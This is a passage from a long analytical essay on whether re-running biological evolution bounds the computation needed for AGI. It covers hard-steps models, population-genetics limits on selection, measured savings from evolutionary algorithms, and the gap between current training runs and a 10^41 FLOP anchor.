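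They assumed almost nothing about these times at first, spreading the probability for each step evenly over orders of magnitude, from about five minutes (the doubling time of fast-growing bacteria) to 10^19 years. They then updated on the dates in the fossil record, correcting for the fact that we could only have seen a history in which every step finished before the deadline.

The dates made very fast steps unlikely, since a step that took a billion years probably doesn't have an average time of a hundred million. They didn't count against extremely slow steps, because observers would find the same dates however slow those steps were. Before taking the dates into account, the model gave an 18 percent probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1 percent chance of completing all four steps in time. Afterwards, that probability was 0.03 percent, and the model gave about 89 percent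 probability that the chance is below one in 10^24, or roughly one success among all the stars in the observable universe.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The data can't distinguish slow steps from absurdly slow ones, so the probability given to absurdly slow ones comes largely from the starting assumptions. If the longest average time allowed were 10 billion years instead of 10^19, half of the probability would go to cases where a planet has more than a 1 percent chance of evolving intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a low maximum unreasonable, given how little anyone knows about the processes. They don't adopt SIA, which they report would reverse their conclusion. Three of their four steps came before the first neuron, and the combined figure doesn't show how much of the improbability comes from the fourth.

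*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) disputes the assumption that the steps were improbable. Mills and colleagues reviewed published lists of hard steps and examined the five most popular: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The main reason to call these steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, but the paper offers other possible explanations for this.

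An evolutionary step that seems to have happened only once may have happened at other times in lineages that died out without leaving a trace. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired its own photosynthetic partner separately, about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know that this had happened twice.

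An evolutionary breakthrough can also prevent itself from happening again. The first organisms to make it may fill the niche so fully that later ones can't compete, or may change the planet so that the breakthrough can't recur. For example, photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun.

If the steps were likely, something else must explain why they took so long, and the main candidate is again oxygen. The highest permanent settlements suggest that people need at least 53 to 59 percent of the present oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about 400 million years. On those figures, people could not have lived on Earth for the first 91 percent of its history. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, we appeared less than a third of the way through the period when we could have lived here, which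 removes most of the coincidence Carter described.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and they suggest testing both views by observing planets around other stars. If they are right, many older Earth-like planets should have oxygen-rich atmospheres. They also accept that intelligence might have depended on geological luck, since other planets may never accumulate oxygen. That kind of luck wouldn't matter in a simulation, because an engineer can set the simulated air to any composition or leave it out.

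Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their model in which the last two steps were impossible until oxygen levels rose. Fast steps became much more plausible, but the model still assigned over 60 percent of the probability to cases where intelligence has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because the fossil record is compatible with hard steps but doesn't require them. Which of these two facts someone finds more important will depend on how likely they already thought extreme luck was.

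### Converting luck into computation

Erdil raised this problem for Cotra's figure in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, which also contains the estimate from sunlight. If evolution ran on many planets and succeeded on only a few, the obvious correction is to multiply 10^41 FLOP by N. Erdil worried that this could make the anchor worthless, because N might be arbitrarily large in an infinite universe.

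John Schulman (not the Shulman of the 2012 paper) replied that multiplying by N overstates the computation needed, because many short runs achieve much less than one long run of the same total length. Suppose two locks must be opened in order, and each takes 100 hours on average. Someone with one hour has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of opening both, so people working an hour each would need about 20,000 person-hours per success. One person with no time limit would need only 200 hours on average. Separate people need far longer because each one starts again at the first lock.

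The chance of completing n hard steps in a run of length T is proportional to T^n, so doubling the length of the run multiplies the chance by 2^n. Multiplying the chance by N requires a run N^(1/n) times as long. The formula holds only while success is unlikely.

Erdil used Hanson's model of how often fast-spreading alien civilisations arise to get a value for N. Ahuja and Schmidt report that the model's middle scenario has one such civilisation for every 10^20 planets and about six hard steps (plausibly 3 to 12). Combining these numbers gives the following corrections.

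| Hard steps | Factor by which the run must be longer | Cotra's 10^41 FLOP after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 3 | 5×10^6 | 5×10^47 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2×10^44 |
| 12 | 50 | 5×10^42 |

The correction is smaller when there are more hard steps. If the odds against success are fixed at 10^20 to one, dividing them among more steps makes each step easier, and running evolution modestly longer makes every step more likely. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil concluded the increase is at most six orders of magnitude, to 10^47 FLOP, which is close to the result for three steps.

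The correction for luck could also be zero. Erdil suggests that the abilities that matter for general intelligence may all have appeared within the last 10 million years. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart, so a change that quick probably wasn't one. If hard steps were typically as fast as the change from apes to people, there would have to be about a hundred of them, which is too many for a planet that will stay habitable for another billion years. Erdil takes the absence of visible aliens as evidence that evolution was very lucky at some point, but that luck may have been needed only for an early step such as the origin of life, which engineers can skip by using computers.

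This argument depends on when the wait for the last step began. If human intelligence could have evolved only from apes like our common ancestor with chimpanzees, the wait was about six million years. With six hard steps in 5.6 billion years, the chance that a given step takes that long or less is under 1 percent. If human intelligence could have evolved from any primate, the wait was perhaps 70 million years, and the chance of one that short is about 7 percent. If it needed only the wormlike ancestor we share with octopuses, the wait was at least 560 million years, which is ordinary for a hard step. In that case, the speed of human evolution after the split from chimpanzees would be no evidence against luck.

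The upper end is no more certain, because it relies on Hanson's 10^20 and on dividing the improbability equally among the steps, which the dates of the steps can't confirm. If one step after the first neurons accounted for all of it, the correction would be twenty orders of magnitude. On the other hand, an engineer can copy the state of a successful run into all the others, which can't happen between planets. A hundred lock-pickers who could share an opened lock in this way would open both locks in about two hours, so short parallel runs would be as good as a long one. The engineer would have to recognise that a step has happened, which may be difficult if its benefits take another 100 million years to appear.

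Longer runs also don't help with every kind of bad luck. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that few of the early designs can be extended to human level. The first design to evolve fills the niches and keeps out better ones. Observers couldn't detect such dead ends from the timing of their own evolution, because evolution would proceed at the usual pace on the lucky planets. A simulation stuck with a poor design could run ten times as long and still be stuck, so the engineers would have to start again, and in this case the computation required would rise in proportion to N.

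## How much computation designed selection could save

Good engineering lowers the computation a re-run needs. Shulman and Bostrom thought designed selection might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they gave no way to choose between those figures, and nobody has found a reliable one since. Population genetics does put some limits on how much could be saved, and experiments with evolving programs and neural networks have measured a few of the savings.

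### Where natural selection wastes effort

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and intelligence is only one way of doing that. Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways this makes natural selection a poor method for producing intelligence. The table lists a remedy for each.

| Source of waste | Effect on the evolution of intelligence | Engineer's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Selection for other traits | A clever animal with weak lungs leaves few descendants | Score candidates only on tests of intelligence |
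| The cost of brains | A larger brain needs more food and takes longer to mature | Leave food and slow growth out of the score |
| Early death | A short life gives learning little time to pay off | Let each candidate live long enough to use what it learns |
| Local optima | Every small change makes the animal worse, although a better design exists further away | Keep some worse candidates for a while, or set tests that get harder gradually |
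| Arms races with parasites | Much of the selection goes into keeping up with disease | Leave parasites out |
| Repeated lethal mutations | The same fatal changes keep occurring | Record them and skip them |
| Patterns among mutations | Similar mutations often have similar effects, but nature makes no use of this | Estimate which kinds of change tend to help and try those more often |

Some of these remedies save less computation than they seem to. An embryo with a lethal mutation usually dies before it has a working brain, so skipping it saves almost no neural computation. Leaving out immune cells saves none, because a count of neural computation doesn't include them. Arms races with parasites still matter, because when disease determines which animals breed, intelligence has less influence on which ones do.

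The remedies can also conflict. Letting candidates live longer gives learning more time to pay off, but it makes each test more expensive.

The largest saving could come from simulating fewer animals. Most of Cotra's 10^41 FLOP goes to simulating nematodes. Suppose a million animals at a time were enough, each using the 10^11 FLOP/s that Cotra allowed for a mouse-like model. Over her 10^16 seconds, they would use 10^33 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude less. Suppose intelligence also accounts for 1 percent of the differences in breeding success among wild animals. Selecting animals only by a test of intelligence might then achieve the same progress in a hundredth of the time, reducing the total to 10^31 FLOP. If each test took only a thousandth of an animal's lifetime, the total would fall to 10^28 FLOP.

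Together, those three guesses reduce the computation by thirteen orders of magnitude, and none of them is absurd. A sceptic could put the reduction at only a factor of two, by assuming that evolution needed the whole animal kingdom to find the one lineage that led to people, that behaviour already accounts for half of the differences in breeding success, and that nobody can judge a learner without watching it learn for a lifetime.

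### How much information selection can add

Population genetics is a firmer starting point because it puts an upper bound on how quickly selection can shape a genome. Selection adds two bits of information when it determines which of DNA's four letters occupies a position. The human genome has about 3×10^9 letters, so it could hold at most 6×10^9 bits. The real amount is probably far lower because much of the sequence is partly random.

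An old argument limits selection to a few bits of information per generation. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive, selection has picked one child in eight, which provides three bits. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* put the limit at about one bit per generation for a whole population of mammals. An addendum reports that a simple simulation of sexual reproduction did not match this result.

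The physicist David MacKay explained why sex speeds up evolution so much. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. If mutation supplies all the variation, a population gains at most about one good bit per generation. If parents also shuffle their genomes together, the population can gain about √G per generation.

The square root comes from the spread among the children, which grows with the square root of the genome's length. If a genome has 10,000 bits, half of them good, then after shuffling the children have 5,000 good bits on average, typically give or take about 50. Keeping the better half of the children raises the average by about 40. A genome a hundred times as long would have ten times the spread, so the same selection would gain about 400 good bits. The essay's follow-up, *Speed Limit and Complexity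 Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, gives the same explanation for how a population gets rid of harmful mutations. Andrews and Salzberg, in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, generalised MacKay's model to help explain when genetic algorithms are more powerful than methods that improve a single candidate by random steps.

MacKay's figure depends on the assumption that every good bit helps by the same amount, whatever the rest of the genome contains. Robert Worden, who in 1995 had published a limit of a small fraction of a bit per generation, objects that this assumption is too unrealistic to apply to any living thing. Genes often work only in combination, and shuffling them breaks up combinations as well as creating them.

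Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit that doesn't need MacKay's assumption:

bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the size of the population, and k is the number of parents selected for each child, which is two in sexual reproduction and one in asexual reproduction. C measures how unequal the animals' chances of breeding are. In their example, N is 10,000 and C is a modest 0.03, so the limit is 600 bits per generation.

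The table applies these limits to the human lineage since it split from the chimpanzee lineage. Six million years at 20 years per generation is 300,000 generations. The last column gives the time needed to specify a tenth of the genome, or 6×10^8 bits.

| Limit | Bits per generation | Bits in 300,000 generations | Generations for a tenth of the genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacKay, mutation alone | 1 | 3×10^5 | 6×10^8 |
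| Hledík and colleagues' example | 600 | 1.8×10^8 | 10^6 |
| MacKay, with shuffling | 77,000 | More than the genome can hold | 8,000 |

At one bit per generation, selection could have added less than 40 kilobytes to the human genome since the split, and at 600 bits, about 22 megabytes. Hledík and colleagues think their own example is unlikely to have happened, because strong selection is less efficient and changing conditions can undo earlier progress.

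Someone planning a re-run needs to know how much information is gained per animal tested. Hledík and colleagues point out that the number of fitness tests determines how much computation a genetic algorithm takes, and their limit on information gain grows in proportion to that number. Dividing 600 bits by 10,000 animals gives 0.06 bits per test, so specifying a tenth of a human genome would take at least 10^10 tests. Even if every test simulated a human brain for 32 years, at 10^24 FLOP each, the total would be 10^34 FLOP.

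That is seven orders of magnitude below Cotra's evolution anchor and close to her genome anchor of 3×10^33 FLOP, which assumes a much cleverer search than mutation and selection. By Baum's rough estimate of 10^30 to 10^40 creatures, evolution tested at least 10^20 times as many as this limit requires.

So the limits on information don't rule out very large savings. But those savings may not be achievable, because 10^10 tests are enough only if nearly every test moves the genome in a useful direction. A population stuck at a local optimum can go through any number of tests without improving. It's also unclear how much of the genome a re-run would need to specify. If the instructions for a brain that can learn take up 10^7 bits, the number of tests needed falls by another factor of 60.

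### A larger space of designs

All of these calculations assume an encoding in which human-level intelligence is possible and reachable. Jennifer Lin doubts that engineers know how to write one, arguing in *a review of the bio anchors report* (2022) that evolution searched a much larger space of brain designs than the algorithms of 2020 cover, and that nobody can yet specify that space.

Ahuja and Schmidt quote Lin on how brains differ from artificial networks. The brain's wiring seems much more complicated, with signals running backwards as well as forwards, and some theories hold that this interplay is central to intelligence. The rule that determines how a brain's state changes from one moment to the next also seems more complicated. And a brain's structure changes during life, whereas engineers normally fix an artificial network's structure before training.

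Lin suggests measuring the size of the space of possible designs and then working out how much computation various methods would need to search it. Trying every design would give an upper limit too high to be useful. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, but they can form about 90,000 one-way connections. If each connection is either present or absent, there are about 10^27,000 possible wiring diagrams, even ignoring how strong the connections are and how they change.

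Evolution searched through genomes, so it could try only brains that a few rules of growth can produce. An engineer has to choose an encoding that restricts the search in a comparable way, without knowing which features matter. If the encoding is too narrow, it includes no intelligent brains, and if it is too broad, the search may never find the intelligent brains it includes.

A search over the wrong designs fails however efficiently it runs, even if it simulates every neuron on Earth. This could cancel any of the savings above. Ahuja and Schmidt treat this objection as raising the estimate by an unknown amount, which seems right.

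A reader who replied to Lin thought the disagreement was a matter of intuition. The reader said Lin gives about a 50 percent chance that the brain has a special design that engineers would miss even with 10^44 FLOP, while Cotra gives about 10 percent. The reader thought even 5 percent was generous, given AI progress and what is known about the brain. No existing calculation can settle this. The evidence most likely to change the odds is whether systems with simple, known designs keep gaining abilities that people once thought they lacked.

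### Savings that experiments have measured

For a long time, experiments with evolutionary algorithms gave little reason for optimism. Yampolskiy reviewed the field in 2018 and found no case in which a program had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He counted software as non-trivial if an average programmer would need at least an hour to write it. In one project, evolving a program that printed "hi" took 5,700 generations, and the program contained stray characters that weren't valid code. A program that printed "I love all humans" took more than six million.

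Lenski and colleagues' Avida experiment gives a minimum for how much computation well-chosen rewards can save. Populations rewarded for simpler functions evolved EQU about once per 27 million genotypes, while populations without those rewards never evolved it in more than a billion. If we treat each genotype as a separate trial, the success rate without the rewards could be as high as one in 350 million, at 95 percent confidence. The rewards therefore cut the number of genotypes needed by a factor of at least 13. The true saving could be much larger, since nobody knows how long the unrewarded populations would have taken.

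In some of the successful lineages in the same experiment, a mutation that was harmful when it appeared was a step towards EQU. An engineer who tried to remove apparent waste by discarding every candidate that scored below its parent would have lost those steps. Lenski and colleagues also found that no particular simpler function was essential for evolving EQU, which is encouraging for anyone who has to design a series of rewards without knowing the route in advance.

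Evolving neural networks is harder because a useful network has many more parts that can change. *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) notes that the older successes often involved networks orders of magnitude smaller than those in deep learning. One exception was a method that could evolve networks with more than 100,000 connections by using an indirect encoding, in which a short description generates the whole network.

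That paper responded to a surprising result from OpenAI. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues there tested an *evolution strategy*, a kind of evolutionary algorithm that works on a single network. The algorithm makes many copies of the network with small random changes, scores each copy, and shifts the original towards the changes that scored well. They compared it with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards and uses calculus to work out how to adjust its parameters.

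With 1,440 processor cores, the evolution strategy trained a simulated human figure to walk in ten minutes. On 51 Atari video games, using about the same amount of computation as a standard reinforcement learning method, it did better on 23 and worse on 28. It needed three to ten times as much play, but each step took only about a third of the computation because it didn't calculate derivatives. On these tasks, blind variation was only slightly less efficient than a method with more information about which changes would help.

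In 2025 a team at Cognizant AI Lab used evolution strategies to adjust all the parameters of language models that had billions of parameters, with only 30 altered copies at each step. On a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, the models improved more than they did with standard reinforcement learning. Later that year, a group based largely at Oxford found a way to make the random changes with less computation, which sped up training about a hundredfold when billion-parameter models were trained with large populations.

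The first result is hard to explain with simple theory, because thirty random directions out of several billion should carry almost no information about the best direction. The likely explanation is that the models had already learned nearly everything they needed, so many different small changes could improve their scores. The result is therefore good evidence about adjusting a capable model but poor evidence about producing one from a few hundred random neurons.

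Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, replaces random mutation with a language model that reads a program and proposes a change. An automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the basis for further proposals. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier general method, from 1969, took 49. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of proposals, whereas its earlier system FunSearch had used millions.

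This is the last remedy in the table of wasted effort, carried much further than Shulman and Bostrom described. Most of the language model's proposals at least make sense because it learned from a great deal of code that people spent decades writing. So although AlphaEvolve clearly produces non-trivial software by Yampolskiy's definition, it doesn't start from scratch. A re-run that begins with simple nervous systems would have no comparable collection of brain designs to learn from.

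| Change of method | Task | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for simpler functions | Evolving EQU in Avida | At least 13-fold in genotypes tested |
| Reinforcement learning instead of an evolution strategy | Atari games | 3- to 10-fold in experience; little or none in computation |
| Cheaper random changes | Training billion-parameter language models | About 100-fold in speed |
| AlphaEvolve instead of FunSearch | Mathematical and programming problems | Roughly 1,000-fold in proposals |

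These savings range from almost nothing to about three orders of magnitude. That is far less than the gap between the K computer and the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, which is 15 orders of magnitude using the printed figure of 10^31 FLOP/s and 18 using the corrected figure of 10^34. Multiplying the rows together would be a mistake because they measure different quantities on unrelated tasks.

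The comparison also slightly understates how much computation engineers could save over evolution. Each row compares two designed methods, and even the less efficient one was usually far better directed than natural evolution. Measuring the saving directly would require a task that both evolution and engineers had completed, along with counts of the computation engineers used and the share of evolution's computation that went into that task. For general intelligence, neither figure is available, and no experiment has measured the saving.

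### Hobbhahn's case for 3 percent

The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, thinks the savings are large enough that Cotra's evolution anchor deserves very little attention. Hobbhahn's best guess for its weight is 3 percent, compared with Cotra's 10 percent. Hobbhahn argues that the usual training method for neural networks is much more efficient than an evolutionary algorithm, and that engineers can skip large parts of what evolution had to do by building human knowledge into a system.

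That training method is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. It runs a network on a small batch of examples, measures the error, and works backwards through the network to find how the error would change if each parameter were slightly higher or lower. It adjusts all the parameters at once and repeats with another batch. Working backwards takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards, however many parameters there are.

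Someone without this method could find the same slopes by changing one parameter at a time and testing the result. For a network with a billion parameters, each adjustment would take a billion tests, compared with the equivalent of about three for SGD, so the saving in this extreme case is more than eight orders of magnitude. Song, Choromanski and colleagues (2021) report in *ES-ENAS* that methods based on mutation suffer from a "curse of dimensionality" when a problem has a great many continuous parameters.

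The experiments with evolution strategies show that the gap is often smaller than that. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, even find that one class of evolutionary algorithms is equivalent to SGD in certain settings. But two methods can follow the same path using very different amounts of computation, and mutation needs extra tests to get information about the slope. Hobbhahn is surely right that SGD is the better way to set the parameters of a large network.

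The best reply is that evolution did more than set parameters. Hannun separates an individual's learning during its lifetime from the development of its species, and puts almost all AI research of 2021 in the first category. SGD belongs there too, because it tunes a network whose structure, learning rule and goal people have already chosen. Evolution had to find the equivalents of all three, and Hannun argues that most of the computation behind human intelligence went into that search, which lasted about a billion times longer than a childhood.

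SGD can't easily take over this part of the work. It relies on calculating how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the error, and many design choices, such as whether a connection exists, can't be varied in tiny steps. Hannun notes that genetic algorithms are especially useful for such problems, though by 2021 they had done little to improve the best machine learning, and people designing by hand usually did better.

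*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* gives the reply some support. It describes an experiment in which networks went through simulated natural selection and then learned individually. After selection alone, they performed about as well as networks that had not gone through it, but they could then reach the best performance after a short period of further training. This is what we would expect if evolution mainly produces brains that learn quickly. However, a reviewer found the experimental set-up incomplete and questioned how much of the effect came from selection.

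Hobbhahn's second reason partly answers the reply. Engineers can reason about designs, copy features of the brain and keep whatever worked last time, so they don't have to search blindly. Their search uses very little computation compared with 10^41 FLOP, but it succeeds only if people can think of a good enough design, which Lin doubts.

The 3 percent therefore depends less on the efficiency of SGD than on a judgment about network designs. If the networks that engineers already know how to build can become generally intelligent with enough training, evolution's search for brain designs is irrelevant to the computation required, and even 3 percent may be too much. If they can't, SGD's efficiency won't help, because it will be training the wrong kind of network.

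## What the training of real AI systems shows

Hobbhahn gives the evolution anchor a low weight because he assumes that existing kinds of neural network will be enough. AI companies have been testing that assumption since 2020 by training such networks with far more computation each year. The largest training run with a public estimate took about 5×10^26 FLOP, roughly fourteen orders of magnitude less than the anchor's 10^41.

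### The largest runs so far

Companies rarely publish how much computation they used to train a model, so most figures are outside estimates. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. A human brain would need 16,000 years to do that much computation, equal to the first 32 years of about 500 human lives. By Cotra's figures, all the animals alive at one time do that much in 50 seconds.

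xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the record should have risen roughly sevenfold by September 2026. There may be larger runs that nobody outside the companies has measured. But some companies have also been getting better models without them. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a statement from Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including the later stages of training, and often considerably less. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest ones may have used more.

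Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is one of the models below 10^26 FLOP. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports its results on software tasks set by METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do. It succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a human expert around 12 hours (with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours). Of 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. By then AI agents had also written a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though they had a very exact specification and the compiler had some flaws.

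Later models are stronger, but none has yet made human researchers unnecessary. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say AI reaches the level of a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In November they forecast that this would probably happen in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress.

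### When training would reach 10^41 FLOP

The gap between Grok 4 and the evolution anchor is a factor of 2×10^14, or 14.3 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, converts fivefold annual growth to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 20 years, so a run of 10^41 FLOP would take place around the beginning of 2046.

The date is sensitive to the growth rate. The table starts from Grok 4's release and tries several rates that Epoch AI reports.

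| Growth per year | What grows at that rate | Years to 10^41 FLOP | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | Training runs, top of Epoch AI's range | 18 | 2043 |
| 5× | Training runs, central estimate | 20 | 2046 |
| 4× | Training runs, bottom of the range | 24 | 2049 |
| 3.3× | All the AI computing capacity in the world | 28 | 2053 |
| 2.5× | The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 36 | 2061 |
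| 1.49× | Computation per dollar spent on chips | 83 | 2108 |

The 2046 date assumes that spending can keep rising fast enough, which it almost certainly can't. Epoch AI finds that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Even if the largest run cost only $100 million today, after about eleven years of that growth it would cost as much as the world economy now produces in a year, and it would still be more than six orders of magnitude short of 10^41 FLOP. The last row of the table shows the result if budgets stay flat and only the chips improve.

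The electricity supply would also become a limit at about the same time. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the power needed to train frontier models doubles every year. The largest data centers draw about a gigawatt, so after twenty more doublings a training run would need a million gigawatts, about 300 times the world's current electricity use. Even that would be too little to perform 10^41 FLOP in a year. If each FLOP takes 1,000 bit erasures, the chips would have to be nearly ten times as efficient as the Landauer limit allows.

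A single run also can't outgrow the world's supply of chips. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that this supply has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a run used 1 percent of the supply and later runs grew fivefold a year, a single run would need all of it within about eleven years. Buying out competitors wouldn't help much, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was already using 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs, and thinks that runs could stop getting longer around 2027.

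None of these limits applies yet. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, or about 3×10^21 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. At full capacity, it could perform 7×10^28 FLOP in nine months, well over a hundred times the computation used to train Grok 4. It would take about a trillion years to perform 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra's lowered anchor of 10^36 FLOP, which allows for better algorithms, is much closer, at 9.3 orders of magnitude above Grok 4's training compute. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would reach this anchor around 2039. Under the same cost assumptions, however, a single run would already cost more than the world's entire annual output about two years earlier.

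### If AGI arrives long before 10^41

If a company built AGI with a training run of 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP, the evolution anchor would have been a correct upper limit, but at least thirteen orders of magnitude too high, so it would have ruled out very little.

That outcome would support the conclusion of the argument from problem difficulty, that engineers can use their own methods to create what evolution produced. It would support the argument from evolutionary algorithms much less, because a language model doesn't start from nothing.

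Training a language model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. The standard measure of its performance is the pretraining loss, which falls as the predictions improve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as measuring how well the model can compress the information in text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns to solve science problems, write code and work as an assistant.

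People wrote most of that text, and it contains the results of a lot of thinking, including proofs, recipes, arguments, working programs and corrections of other people's mistakes. A network that learns to predict the text doesn't have to discover arithmetic or language, or work out which problems are worth solving.

A rough upper limit on the computation behind this inheritance comes from counting all human thought. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had 32 years of thought at 10^15 FLOP/s, the total is 10^35 FLOP, two hundred million times as much as Grok 4's training. Only a tiny part of that thinking ended up in writing that survives. Evolution had to produce human brains before anyone could write, so the full computation from the first neurons to Grok 4 also includes evolution's 10^41 FLOP, compared with which the training run is negligible.

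So even if AGI took little computation to train, that would not show that anyone could find intelligence from scratch with the same amount. A forecast of AGI doesn't need to count the computation that went into producing human text, because engineers already have the text. A re-run of evolution would have to do without it.

There is some evidence that designed methods can learn without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing only against itself, and became stronger than any person. But its designers gave it the rules, and a board game can be simulated perfectly and always ends with a clear result. Language models can also learn to do more than imitate through reinforcement learning, but this starts with a network already trained on human text. An agent that became generally intelligent in a simulated world, without any human data, would be far better evidence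 about a re-run of evolution.

### Is training like evolution or like a childhood?

Comparing 5×10^26 with 10^41 assumes that a training run corresponds to evolution. The researcher Steven Byrnes disputed this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). Like Hannun, he separates evolution, which produced a brain that can learn, from what that brain learns during one life. Byrnes thinks that training corresponds to learning during one life, and that engineers will probably write the learning algorithm themselves instead of evolving it.

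| | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart of evolution | The training run | Engineers' research |
| Counterpart of the genome | The model's parameters | The code that defines the network and how it learns |
| Counterpart of a lifetime's learning | What the finished model picks up in use | The training run |
| Natural total to compare with the training run | 10^41 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |

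Part of Byrnes's case is that finding the learning algorithm by trial and error would take a full training run for every candidate. At 10^26 FLOP per run, testing a million candidates would take 10^32 FLOP. People can instead write a learning algorithm in a few pages of code because they understand roughly what it should do, and they can leave a few settings, such as the learning rate, to an automatic search.

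AI companies work broadly like this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that they spend a lot of computation on experiments to find the best training recipes. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, calls such experiments essential before a company commits to a large run. The published size of a training run therefore excludes the computation used to find its recipe.

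That search has still used very little computation compared with evolution. A hundred data centers as large as Colossus 2, running for ten years, would perform about 10^32 FLOP, a generous estimate for all AI research to date. The thinking of a hundred thousand researchers over the same period would add only 3×10^28 FLOP. If those algorithms turn out to be good enough for AGI, engineers will have found them with at least nine orders of magnitude less computation than evolution needed for its part of the job. But engineers also had a working example to borrow from, since the first artificial neurons were simplified models of real ones.

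On Byrnes's reading, Grok 4 should be compared with the lifetime anchor. Its training took about 500 lifetimes' worth of computation, which is within the factor of a thousand that Cotra allowed for engineers' inefficiency. But language models don't fit this reading perfectly. A trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, with no change to its parameters. Training produced the procedure it uses to do this, without anyone writing it, and that is closer to what evolution did for the brain. I know of no agreed way to divide a run's 5×10^26 FLOP between the role of evolution and the role of lifetime learning.

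### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky argued that no comparison of this kind can tell us when AGI will arrive. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have forecast AGI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use power differently, so the brain's consumption doesn't show how much a computer would need. Yudkowsky thought that natural selection and gradient descent also use computation so differently that the amount one needs to produce intelligence can't be used to estimate the amount the other needs.

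Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. He reasoned that if the methods of 2020 would take until the 2050s, people would look for better ones and probably find them before then. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares this to the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could build by 1920.

Carl Shulman, co-author of the 2012 estimate, was among those who replied that progress in AI has in practice followed computation. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra thinks so because researchers had proposed many of the successful algorithms decades before computers were fast enough to make them competitive. Cotra also cites the growth in the computation used in AI, which had increased about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while one measure of algorithmic efficiency had improved only 44-fold since 2012.

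Developments since then have mostly supported the replies. Alexander finds that, as of 2026, the paradigm has not changed and the predictable relationship between scale and performance has largely held. He counts only one real break since the forecast, around 2024, when companies began giving models more computation to work through a problem before answering. He doubts this is the kind of insight Yudkowsky had in mind.

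A model's capability doesn't depend on computation alone, though. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet the publication Transformer reports that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that it lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements. Anthropic's results with 10^26 FLOP or less also suggest that computation isn't the only factor.

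Yudkowsky's objection also still holds for evolution. Researchers have seen performance improve as training grew from about 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP, which is good evidence of what another factor of ten will do. But it doesn't show how many FLOP of gradient descent are equivalent to one FLOP of computation in a nematode's nervous system.

### How the 2020 forecast fared

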